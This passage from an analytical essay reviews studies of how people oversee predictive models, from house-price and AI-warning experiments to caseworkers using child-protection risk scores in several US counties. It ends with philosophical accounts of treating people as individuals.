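Without the photograph, people improved on the model by about $3,000, which could easily be chance. With it, they improved on the model by about $15,000, even though their own estimates were much worse than the model's. Private information therefore made these volunteers useful overseers of a model that was better at the task than they were. Most of the bail judges also had private information but did worse than their algorithm. One possible reason is that a photograph shows something relevant about every house, whereas a judge has to work out which details about a defendant matter.

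Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, asked whether it helps to tell people which facts the model lacks. Their 664 participants each priced 24 houses, seeing eight facts about each house and a model's prediction. The model used only five of those facts and had no data on the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating or the quality of the materials. One group was not told about the missing facts, a second read about them once at the start, and a third saw them highlighted for every house. For the first twelve houses, everyone learned the true price after each guess.

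On the last twelve houses, all three groups had a lower average error than the model, by $17,500 with no prompt, $15,600 with a single prompt and $20,200 with constant reminders. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Participants who had a lot of experience browsing homes had tended to rely on their own judgement, and some had dismissed the model altogether, but with constant reminders they were more likely to start from its prediction and adjust for what it had missed. The single prompt slightly increased errors among less experienced participants. Holstein and colleagues suspect that it made them trust the model less without showing them how to correct it.

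This is weak evidence against giving overseers a list of model inputs. Even the participants who were told nothing had twelve rounds of feedback to notice that the model's estimates were too low for houses with good materials. The official in the county office gets no such feedback, because if she sends a visitor she never learns what would have happened without one. She may also have hundreds of facts to look through, so a list would save her more work than it saved the participants, who had only eight.

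The heating shows another problem with such lists. It predicts a house's price quite well by itself, but adding it to the model raised accuracy by less than one percentage point because the other facts already carried most of the same information. Similarly, the county's model might have no field for a parent's drinking but use arrests for drunk driving. An official who saw no mention of drinking on the list would add it to the score and count part of it twice. Holstein and colleagues did not see participants make this mistake, possibly because ten of the twelve practice houses had the same type of heating and participants quickly learned from feedback to disregard it.

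### Judging a chatbot's advice

People who evaluate chatbots face a similar problem when they rate an answer without knowing who asked the question. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) defines "user welfare safety" as how safe a language model's advice is for the person who acts on it, given their circumstances and vulnerabilities. Advice to skip meals two days a week may be harmless for one user but dangerous for another who takes insulin, even if both asked the same question.

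The paper compares the safety scores a judge gives with and without the user's context, and tests whether the difference depends on how vulnerable the user is. This design isolates the effect of knowing the user, because the advice can stay the same while only the judge's information changes. The paper also examines what happens when users tell the chatbot a realistic amount about themselves. This is a different remedy because it relies on users to know which facts matter and mention them.

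A lower score from a better-informed judge does not prove that the advice would have done harm. The judge might overreact to the word "diabetes", as some bail judges seem to have overreacted to a missing telephone number. The judge also receives the relevant circumstances in writing, whereas the official has to find out about the aunt for herself. *Safe for Whom?* presents its approach as exploratory, not as a finished method for evaluating chatbots on a large scale.

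### Warning people where a model fails

Research on overseers' knowledge of the system often starts from the idea of a mental model, a person's picture of what an AI system does well and badly. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argued in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) that how well people and AI perform together depends on these mental models as well as on the AI's accuracy.

The simplest way to improve what an overseer knows about a system is to describe its weaknesses in writing. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 online workers. Each labelled 30 items, either spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answer, and some saw the answer plus a warning on the ten items from two groups where the AI did badly. The "AI" was a set of prepared answers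 that were right on 95% of ordinary items, 40% of one difficult group and 20% of the other.

People with the AI and the warnings did better on reviews (by 6 to 22 percentage points, allowing for chance) and birds (by 0 to 16) than people working alone, but not on satellite images, where people alone were already right about 90% of the time. They did not do significantly better overall on any of the three tasks than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings.

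The warnings helped most with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answer followed its mistakes and did worse than people with no AI, and the warnings prevented this. But on the reviews where the AI was "20% accurate", people with warnings did no better than people without them. A review is either genuine or fake, so they could have been right 80% of the time by always reversing the AI's answer on those reviews. They apparently did not know how to use the accuracy figure, even though it appeared next to each review it applied to.

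Explaining individual answers has also helped less than hoped. Bansal and a later team ran studies with 1,626 users on three tasks for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). In every condition, people with AI help did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve results over showing the AI's confidence.

### Lessons with practice

Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, went further and trained people. Their software searched past cases for types where people relied on the AI too much or too little, and described each type in words, such as clear highways at night with little traffic. In each lesson, the participant tried an example, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then read the rule for that type of case and how accurate people and the AI were on it.

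About 50 people in each condition had to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. Others answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early version of the model behind ChatGPT.

| | Correct on traffic lights | Correct on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
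| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and on-screen advice about when to use it, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points compared with people who had the AI but no lessons, the only significant improvement over that group in either task. Everyone, including the people without lessons, had read a card giving the AI's inputs and its accuracy on several kinds of image. The card alone had not made people better than the AI, and practice seems to have added something. It is less clear that the written rules were responsible. People given a competing set of lessons without those rules reached 80.4% accuracy, and the difference of about two points is within the noise for groups of this size.

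Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed on exam questions. They point out that a person can learn that the AI is bad at a subject and still not know the answer. They therefore repeated the study but asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question. After the lessons, 18 of 20 participants got better at anticipating the AI's failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

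Participants answered the same questions before and after the training, and there was no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from repetition. On questions about machine learning, their success at predicting failures fell from 50% to 8%, apparently because they matched the questions to descriptions from the training that didn't fit.

Stringham and colleagues used two quantities to decide whether a failure pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that the pattern accounts for, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones within the pattern. The double counting in the county's software affected 200 families and accounted for 70 of 100 errors, so its coverage is 70% and its error ratio is 70 to 130, or 0.54. Stringham and colleagues treated an error ratio of 0.5 as high enough to teach.

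Better models may have fewer error patterns that people can be taught. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five patterns above this threshold, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%, so someone who learned it perfectly would still have no warning of almost nine errors in ten. The researchers sorted the problems only by school topic, though, and sorting them differently might have revealed other patterns.

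Knowing that an answer is wrong is also less useful when there are many possible alternatives. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. People who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 29% of the time. If the official can only visit or not visit, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives her the right answer, but if she can also telephone, call the school or arrange for meals, she needs to know something about the family to choose.

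People may also learn different things from practice than from documents. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people carried out a simulated surveillance mission with an AI partner. Some read about the partner first, some trained with it, and some did neither. Those who read the documentation found good strategies fastest, but it also made them so cautious that they missed high scores. The researchers recommend combining documentation with guided practice and time to explore.

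### Comparing the two kinds of knowledge

We can't conclude from these results which kind of knowledge is more useful in general, because the figures depend on how informative the photograph was, how badly the AI failed and how much the participants already knew. The patient history reduced error by 4%, and the photographs reduced the error of people working with the model by about 8%. The lessons cut wrong answers on traffic lights by about 24% but did not reduce them on exam questions.

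A more useful difference is how people could use the two kinds of information. The photograph was evidence about the price, so they could use it directly. A warning about the AI only gave them a reason to check, and its value depended on what they could find by checking. People judging pictures of woodpeckers or traffic lights could look again, but the official may have to telephone somebody.

The picture tasks count against the claim that an overseer always needs information the AI lacks to reduce errors. Participants saw the same image as the AI, and after lessons they were right more often than it was. With the bird photographs, people who had warnings were also more accurate than either the AI or people working alone. This probably does not carry over to risk scores. People are good at seeing things in photographs that a model has missed, but a row of numbers about a family gives them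 much less to notice.

### Has anyone crossed them?

None of these experiments fully varied both kinds of knowledge at once, which researchers would have to do to find out whether an overseer needs both.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What they kept the same |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (Agarwal and colleagues) | Patient history and the AI's estimate | Everyone knew that the AI used only the X-ray |
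| House prices with photographs | The photograph | Everyone had the same introduction to the model |
| House prices with prompts (Holstein and colleagues) | Whether people knew what the model lacked | Everyone saw the missing facts |
| Warnings (Cabrera and colleagues) | Descriptions of the AI's weak spots | Nobody had extra facts about the item |
| Lessons (Mozannar and colleagues) | Practice, rules and on-screen advice | Everyone had read a card about the AI, and nobody had extra facts about the case |

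The radiology experiment comes closest because it crossed two sources of information. But one source was the AI's estimate, which is the output an overseer has to check, and seeing that estimate is not the same as understanding the system that produced it.

A full test for the county could give past cases with known outcomes to four groups of officials. The first group would see only the file and the score. The second would also see the notes of the teacher's call, the third would also get lessons on the model's failures, and the fourth would get both. If officials need both kinds of knowledge, only the fourth group should improve on the model. If either kind is enough, the second and third groups should improve on it too.

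The two kinds of information may also be hard to separate, because facts about a case can teach people about the system. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) describes experiments in which people who received information about the situation they were deciding on became better at working out when and how an imperfect AI was wrong. An official who keeps hearing about relatives who have moved in might work out that the model never takes them into account.

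### Volunteers and officials

Volunteers on short tasks can stand in for officials in some respects, such as showing that a format confuses people or that people can in principle learn a rule about a model. The automation neglect among radiologists shows that professionals also make some basic mistakes with AI advice. Professionals can learn about a system too. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021), radiologists who saw explanations of an AI's diagnoses became able to predict its diagnoses, although predicting its errors is harder.

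The size of an effect changes with expertise. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians who were not radiologists relied more on the AI's reading of an image, and its errors misled them more easily. But expertise in the task doesn't guarantee knowing when to trust the AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of a question-answering contest, teams of middling skill struck the best balance between trusting the AI too much and too little, while some strong teams rejected good advice and some weak ones accepted bad advice.

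Online volunteers can also be poor participants. Stringham and colleagues first recruited through a paid research website. In a pilot with six people, some gave nonsensical reasons for their choices and others misunderstood the task. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six responses, so they recruited people they knew instead. Officials would at least understand what the decision is for, but they might also fear an inquiry if they made a mistake, which a volunteer pricing houses has no reason to do.

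Short experiments also end before overseers get used to the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied hospital records from radiologists who used an AI tool to look for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have started checking it less carefully.

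## Child protection: caseworkers and risk scores

Several American counties give child protection workers a risk score like the one in the example of the hungry boy, and researchers have studied how workers use it. The decisions concern real families, and the workers always have some information that the score leaves out. But the trials vary whether workers see the score, not what else they know, so they provide indirect evidence about the effect of that knowledge.

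### Minutes to decide

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studied a large Colorado county where teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports. One worker looks up the family's history while another takes notes, and within minutes the team decides whether to send an investigator, which it does in about 30% of cases. Many of the other families never find out that somebody reported them. But failing to investigate can be a serious mistake. In California, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had appeared in an earlier report that nobody investigated.

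The Colorado county's model gives each child a score from 1 to 20 to predict whether the county will take the child into foster care within two years. It relies mostly on the household's past contact with child protection. It does not use the new allegation, because the text of incoming reports never reaches the state servers that run the model. A model like this would have no data on the boy's hunger or his aunt.

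The scores are ranks, which makes them easy to misread. A 17 means that the child's predicted risk is higher than that of about 80% of the children the model scores, though it sounds like near-certain danger. In this county, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal and a score of 20 meant 48%, so a child with a 17 would probably stay at home. The workers knew that the risk rose steeply towards the top of the scale, but they seem to have discussed only the score in their meetings.

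Screening workers have usually not met the family. They know it through the caller's report and the agency's records, and the investigator sees the home later. The evidence below is therefore about second-hand knowledge of the person, not knowledge gained through meetings or long relationships.

### The Allegheny fault

Allegheny County introduced its screening tool in August 2016. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, examines the first 17 months, when a fault gave the model incorrect data. Some database queries returned zero instead of the true figure, so the model could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. Information about the adults in a case also changed over time, which caused smaller discrepancies. Across 10,946 referrals, the displayed score was too low in 53%, too high in 24% and correct in 22%, though most of the errors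 were small.

At that time the tool made two predictions, removal from the home and another report to the hotline, and showed the higher score. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that later versions predict only removal, because a high score for another report could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen also showed a flag, and a worker who wanted to close the case needed a supervisor's approval. Because of the fault, 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have had a flag did not.

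The workers did take the tool into account. Before it arrived, they investigated 65% of the cases that would have qualified for a flag, and afterwards 77%. But they investigated these cases at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. They were more likely to investigate a family whose score was too low than a family with the same true score and no error. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since the county was also more likely to offer those families services or reopen an old case.

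The workers may have noticed something wrong with the tool, or they may have just judged the case. If the official reads a worrying report, finds five earlier ones in the county's records and sees a score of 6, she can send a visitor because of the reports without suspecting a fault. The workers in Allegheny could do the same because they had the call and the correct records. The tool showed them a score but none of its inputs. Fogliato and colleagues think that workers might have detected the fault if they had seen the inputs, but might equally have trusted the false zeros and stopped checking the records.

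The simpler explanation is that the workers judged the case, which counts against the claim that an overseer must know how a system fails. The episode also shows that private information can arise by accident. An agency's records normally add little to a score that already uses them, but once the model was receiving zeros, only the workers had the true records. A county that let its staff see only the score and a summary from the same faulty database would have lost this protection.

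The evidence has a serious weakness, however, because the fault did not affect families at random. It could only delete history from families that had some, so the families with scores that were too low may have been in more danger than other families with the same true score. Workers may have investigated them for that reason alone. Nobody has been able to reproduce the fault, so the researchers couldn't work out which earlier cases it would have affected and compare them. They can show that workers did not follow the score blindly, but not how good the workers were at recognising a wrong score.

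There was also a hint of automation bias in the other direction. Workers seemed more likely to investigate when a flag appeared by mistake, and these investigations less often led to anything. But only 41 referrals had a mistaken flag, too few to be sure. Many of the workers had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed, and someone who has always had a score might be slower to go back to the records.

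### A randomised trial in Colorado

For 17 months from November 2020, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned households to two groups. The team could open the score for families in only one group, but had the same reports and records for both. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. Workers wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which the child protection agency does not write. They combined six kinds of visit linked to maltreatment, such as injuries and avoidable trips to the emergency room, into one index. Children in the group with scores did slightly better on the index, by 0.05 standard deviations. If the tool had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, though the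 evidence for this result is somewhat weaker (p = 0.068). Grimon and Mills (2025) put the fall at 29% in an earlier version of the paper.

The largest effect was on the children with the most hospital visits. About 1.5% of children in the group without scores were in the top 1% of the whole sample for hospital visits, compared with about 0.6% in the group with scores. This result is statistically stronger, but the researchers had not registered the analysis in advance.

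The tool changed which children the teams chose to investigate at a given score. The number of investigations stayed the same, and a child with a high score was about as likely to be investigated as a child with a low score, with or without the tool. Among children who were not investigated, those whose teams had seen the score later had fewer hospital visits related to harm than those whose teams had not. When teams with the score did investigate, they found an injury in about 11% of cases, compared with 6% for teams without it.

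The teams' notes may help explain how this happened. With the score available, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and similarly more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills suggest that because the score summed up the family's past, the team could focus on the new allegation and on what had changed. In the boy's case, a team might take the 17 as a summary of old reports and turn to what his teacher said this week. The gains were concentrated in difficult cases, including those where the notes contained question marks or words like "unclear". Grimon and Mills's explanation is plausible, but the notes varied a lot in quality and the changes in wording were small.

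The workers also knew what kinds of information the model used and what it predicted, though they got no explanation of individual scores. Their training included cases in which the score should not decide the matter. For example, a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, but state law would still require an investigation. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the tool only summarised history. Grimon and Mills think this understanding helped, but the trial can't confirm it because workers had the same training whichever group a family was in.

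### Would the score have done as well alone?

The trial shows that a score can help a team of workers. An agency deciding whether it needs human overseers has to know whether the workers improve on the score. Testing this directly would have required a third group of families for whom the score alone decided, which the law did not allow. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened in such a group.

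1. They ranked the children in the group without scores by the risk the model had calculated, and supposed that the top 30% got an investigator.
2. Where this matched what the workers had really done, they used the child's real hospital record.
3. Where the workers had investigated and the model would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
4. Where the model would have investigated and the workers had not, they reduced the child's recorded harm by an assumed benefit, and tried a range of values for it.

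The assumption in the third step favours the model, since some of those children were presumably safer because somebody visited. Even so, the teams with scores did slightly better than the model under realistic assumptions about the benefit, though the difference was well within the margin of error. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together outperformed either one alone. The evidence that they outperformed people alone is reasonably good, but it is safer to conclude that workers with scores probably did no worse than the algorithm alone and may have done better.

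The model was also a fairly weak benchmark for the teams, because its developers had not designed it to choose whom to investigate. A child with a score of 20 may already have an open case, so another investigation would add little. As in the earlier worked example, the model estimated the risk, while the teams could also consider whether a visit would help.

A narrower comparison is limited to children who had a score of 20 but whose families the team still left alone. These children later had almost 0.6 standard deviations more hospital harm than average when teams could not see the score, compared with about 0.1 when they could. So teams that knew they were overriding a very high score mostly seem to have picked children who really were safer. This estimate is uncertain too (p = 0.070), but it is the closest these studies come to measuring good overrides.

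### Supervisors in Northampton County

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised evaluation covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors chose which cases needed closer scrutiny, and for some referrals they received a risk score alongside the usual records. Unlike the Colorado teams, they acted differently towards the children with the highest scores. More of these children went into foster care or received services, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

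A fall in later reports is harder to interpret than a fall in injuries. A teacher or neighbour may stop reporting a family because the child is safer, or because the child no longer lives there. The Colorado trial found no clear change in repeat reports even though harm recorded at hospitals fell, and Grimon and Mills regard such counts as a noisy measure of a child's welfare. The Northampton result is still encouraging about officials' use of scores, but it doesn't separate the supervisors' contribution from the score's.

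### Race and poverty

In both Allegheny and the Colorado trial, relying on the score alone would have produced larger gaps between groups than the workers' decisions did. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that if Allegheny had used only the tool to select the same number of cases, it would have investigated 66% of referrals involving Black children and 51% of other referrals. Workers actually investigated 62% and 53%. In Colorado, following the model alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without it.

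The evidence is less clear on whether seeing a score makes workers more even-handed. The gap in Allegheny was nine points both before and after the tool was introduced. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines the same tool, and Grimon and Mills cite an earlier version as finding that disparities decreased. In the Colorado trial, teams with the score investigated fewer Black children with low scores, but the whole sample included only about 170 Black children. Whether a smaller gap is fairer also depends on how many children in each group needed help.

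### "I'm gonna stick with 8"

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed word-for-word transcripts of screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, from soon after the county introduced a similar tool. The transcripts show what workers said to each other when they saw a score, which statistics on decisions can't show. They cover 207 referrals, and the teams had access to the score for only some of them.

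Referrals took about 12 minutes on average, ranging from one minute to 40. Teams spent about three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and three on a first discussion. They opened the score only after reaching an initial decision. The county instructed them to consider it before making a final decision.

All the workers had attended a three-hour training session, where they were told that the score came from historical data and left out the new report. Many understood little beyond that. Some admitted they hadn't read the training materials, and others did not know which records the model used or what the score meant. They expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the model had no criminal justice data and only the team could see that record.

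This mistake is the reverse of the bail judges' double counting. Suppose a father has a recent assault conviction that the score doesn't include. A worker who thinks the score includes it won't adjust for it, even though it is the kind of private information she should add. Reading an accurate list of the model's inputs would help her.

Workers found scores in the middle of the range useless. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, which could have helped workers agree on a threshold, but they discussed only the score. If a score fitted the decision they had already made, they said so and moved on; otherwise they looked for an explanation. In one meeting a worker guessed that the score would be 8, heard that it was 15, asked whether the family had much history, and decided to stick with 8.

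Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which a high score changed the decision. In the first, the team had planned to close a report of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16, a worker reconsidered some cuts that might have been scratches. In the second, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case, but after seeing a score of 20, a worker alerted the colleagues handling that case. In both, the score prompted workers to re-examine the facts in the report, much as Grimon and Mills think it did in their trial.

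The score and the decision were not significantly linked across the referrals (p = 0.72). The estimate is very rough because there were so few cases. It is compatible with a ten-point higher score cutting the odds of an investigation by more than half or raising them by almost 80%.

### Context as a reason and as an excuse

The Douglas County workers often explained a disagreement by pointing to information the model lacked. Many of these points were correct. The model had no data on a recent divorce that had set off a parent's drinking. In another case, its score probably reflected old allegations against a biological parent, although the child was now spending nights with a step-parent. One boy had a score of 19 and a report of suspected neglect. A worker argued for closing the case because the boy did not sound malnourished, had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually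 made it home from school.

These explanations are suspicious because of when the workers gave them. Eiermann and colleagues did not see anyone question a score that agreed with the team, yet the model lacked the new report in those cases too. If a team closes a case and then sees a score of 2, that score is based on no more information about this week's events than a 19 would have been. The workers had a sound general criticism of the model but used it only when the model disagreed with them, so they could use it to defend any decision they had already made.

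The official could fall into the same habit. She closes the boy's case, opens the score, sees a 17 and says that the model doesn't take the aunt into account. That is true and may be a good reason to set the score aside. But if she only thought of the aunt after seeing the score, or would have closed the case even without an aunt, then the aunt didn't affect her decision and only helps her explain the score away. The reason is more convincing if she wrote it down before seeing the score, and if the 17 prompts her to phone the school and check that the aunt is still there.

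The teams may have been right to keep their decisions. They had just spent three minutes reading the history that the score summarises. If they had weighed it properly, the score would have told them little that was new, and a team that changed its mind would have been counting the history twice. Eiermann and colleagues had no information on what later happened to the children, so they can't say how many of the explanations were sound. Their findings do show that an official citing context is poor evidence that context improved the decision. Written reasons for overrides would likewise be poor evidence for an agency judging its overseers.

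Interviews are even more exposed to it, because workers describe their reasoning after the event. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed workers who used the Allegheny tool. The workers' reliance on the score depended partly on what they knew about a case that the model did not, and partly on their beliefs about what the tool could do. They also felt pressure from the organisation over how they used it. The first finding alone would suggest that workers were correcting the model with information it lacked, but the Douglas transcripts raise the question of whether they had that information in mind before they saw the score.

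Kawakami and colleagues found another legitimate reason why workers and the tool disagreed. The tool predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, while workers were concerned with whether the child was safe now. A worker who sets aside a high score for that reason may still fully accept the prediction. A short training session could teach her enough about the model to see that it predicts something different from what she is assessing.

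### Why the results differ

| County | Who saw the score, and when | Did decisions follow the score? | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | Call workers, while screening | More than before, mainly for the highest scores | More investigations led to services or a reopened case |
| Colorado trial | Teams, before they deliberated | No | Less hospital harm |
| Northampton | Supervisors, along with case records | Yes, for the highest scores | Fewer later reports |
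| Douglas | Teams, after a first decision | No clear link | Not measured |

These counties differ in too many ways for the table to work as an experiment, but the Colorado trial and the Douglas study are worth comparing. The same research centre developed both tools, and both predict removal within two years from past records, without using the new report. Workers in Douglas County dismissed the score, and decisions did not follow it in either place. Children in the Colorado trial still had better outcomes, so the lack of a link between scores and decisions in Douglas County is not enough to show that the tool was useless there.

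The order of events may explain part of the difference. In the Colorado trial, the team heard the whole report, opened the score and then deliberated. In Douglas County, the team had already committed to a decision before it saw the score. A team that sees the score before deciding can use it to raise a question about the family, while a team that sees it afterwards is more likely to have to explain it. However, workers who see the score first may rely on it too much, and there is no record of what they would have decided without it.

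The evidence that better understanding of the model explains the difference is weaker than it looks. Workers in both counties had learned the most important fact, that the score ignored the new allegation. In the Colorado trial this seems to have led them to focus on the allegation, while in Douglas County it gave them a reason to dismiss the score. The studies also measured understanding differently, as Grimon and Mills relied on the training and on conversations with supervisors, whereas Eiermann and colleagues could hear ordinary workers talking. Transcripts of the Colorado meetings might have shown the same confusion.

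The Douglas workers were also new to their tool and might have used it better later. The Colorado trial offers little support for this, because the benefit did not grow over the first three quarters, although the quarterly estimates are rough. A larger randomised trial in Douglas County, which Eiermann and colleagues cite, found that workers with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. According to Grimon and Mills, the pandemic disrupted that trial and left it unable to detect effects on children. Chance may also explain some of the contrast, because the main Colorado results are close to the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

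How an office organizes its work around a tool probably matters as much as the tool. In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2024) describe a two-year ethnography of a child welfare agency. Caseworkers there had little time, but they had to collect information about families for the algorithms and do extra work to repair decisions and procedures that the systems had disrupted. A simpler tool led to better outcomes, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it well. Under this kind of time pressure, a worker may know both the family and the software's faults but have no time to act on that knowledge.

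More evidence is coming from *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), which studies how scores affect screening in a large county. It uses a technical limitation in the county's software that affected whether workers had access to a score. Haim and Vaithianathan describe the existing evidence on real-world practice as limited. Vaithianathan led the development of the tool used in the Colorado trial, which is part of a research programme she helps to lead. By contrast, none of the Douglas County researchers helped develop the tool they studied. Vaithianathan's involvement is no reason to reject the favourable results, especially as the main one rests on hospital records, but replications by outsiders would be valuable.

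A county could test the effect of the order by randomly deciding whether a team opens the score before or after its first decision. Before opening the score, every team would write down the facts it considers most important. The county could then check hospital records to see what happened to the children whom teams left alone despite a high score. If those children were as safe as the rest, the teams' explanations were probably good.

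## Whether fair treatment requires being known

Hospital records can show whether a county left children in danger, but not whether it treated their parents fairly. Suppose the official follows the score of 17 and sends a visitor to look through the mother's kitchen. Even if the visit was sensible given the evidence, the mother may object that the county judged her by what usually happens in families with files like hers.

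Her objection can grow into an argument for overseers who know the affected person:

1. The state owes people treatment as individuals.
2. A risk score treats the affected person as a member of a group.
3. Only someone who knows the affected person can treat them as an individual.
4. So a score needs an overseer who knows the affected person.

Legal scholars have defended parts of the idea that fair treatment requires being known. Geddes, in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that predictive algorithms in the courts conflict with the law's commitment to individualised justice. Courts have traditionally tried to understand the actual person through careful evaluation, whereas an algorithm's authority comes from patterns across a population. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, uses "individual justice" to mean assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing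 it to earlier cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. But a human who has never met the family can still exercise judgment, so even if Binns is right, the overseer may not have to know them.

The argument also assumes that the overseer must be the one to provide the individual treatment, but the investigator who visits the home or an official who handles complaints might provide it instead.

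### Two senses of "as an individual"

In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson distinguishes two things people may want when they demand to be treated as individuals. The first is for decisions to be made case by case and in detail. A football manager who adapts the training to each player does this, and so does a town that tests every dog for safety instead of banning certain breeds. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the assessments cost and how bad the mistakes are. New York's transit authority once refused to employ anyone receiving methadone treatment. The US Supreme Court upheld the policy, though it thought the authority was "probably unwise" not to consider applicants individually.

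Or they may be asking for a kind of respect. Eidelson argues that people are individuals in a morally important sense because they are autonomous, meaning that they have wills of their own and have partly made their own lives. To respect that autonomy, a decision-maker has to give reasonable weight to evidence of a person's own choices, where the evidence is relevant and reasonably available. Predictions about the person also have to allow that she may choose differently in future. In Eidelson's example, an employer fails to show this respect when he rejects an applicant for his criminal record despite obvious evidence that the applicant has turned his life around.

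Eidelson was writing about race in American constitutional law, not AI, but the account applies to any judgment about a person. It does not rule out statistics. Eidelson (2013) had already argued in *Treating People as Individuals* that the duty is to respect something about the person, not to avoid generalising.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen makes the duty broader. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, quote his definition: one person treats another as an individual if and only if "all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available" to the first informs the treatment. They test it on the case of Parker, a college's head of admissions, who discards an application because the applicant's name, Muhammad, suggests to him a racial group with a higher crime rate. By Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, Parker's fault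 is that he barely looked at the CV he had. Eidelson would add that Parker overlooked Muhammad's ability to decide for himself how he behaves.

Both accounts have problems. Eidelson objects that Lippert-Rasmussen reduces a wrong against a person to a breach of a general duty to be careful with evidence. A vet who ignores half of a dog's test results is just as careless, but we wouldn't say he failed to respect the dog's individuality. Munch and Knudsen object to Eidelson that wrongly locking someone up disregards her autonomy but not obviously her individuality, so the two can't be the same. They propose that treating people as individuals means noticing that they are agents who act on beliefs, desires and intentions. They add that people sometimes act together, and that overlooking this can also be a mistake.

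These differences affect which facts about the boy's family matter. For Lippert-Rasmussen, the mother's hospital stay and the aunt's arrival both matter because they bear on whether the boy is safe. For Eidelson, the aunt's arrival may also show what kind of parent the mother is, because she didn't choose to fall ill but may have chosen to ask the aunt to move in. On Munch and Knudsen's account, the two women may be looking after the boy together, and an official who assessed the mother alone would miss this.

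None of these accounts requires the official to know the mother personally. Parker could have done much better by reading the CV.

### Humans generalise too

Officials and scores both treat a family as a member of a group. *Differences that make a difference* describes profiling as a universal feature of human thinking, which includes intuitive stereotyping as well as prediction by algorithm. In one of its examples, which involves no software, an employer expects young women to leave their jobs to raise children, and an ambitious applicant who has never considered doing so asks him not to judge her by her group.

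An official who hears about the mother's illness is generalising too. She can conclude that the hunger is probably temporary only because she has beliefs about what usually happens when a parent goes into hospital and a relative steps in. If individual justice forbade all generalising from earlier cases, no official could provide it or learn anything from a fact such as the aunt's arrival.

A weaker version of Binns's idea is more defensible. A good official can ask whether a generalisation fits this family and take account of a fact nobody expected. For example, the double shift a father worked last week might matter in one case in a thousand, and she can notice when it does. A risk model with fixed fields cannot do that, but a language model that reads the case notes sometimes can, so the difference is as much between kinds of system as between humans and machines.

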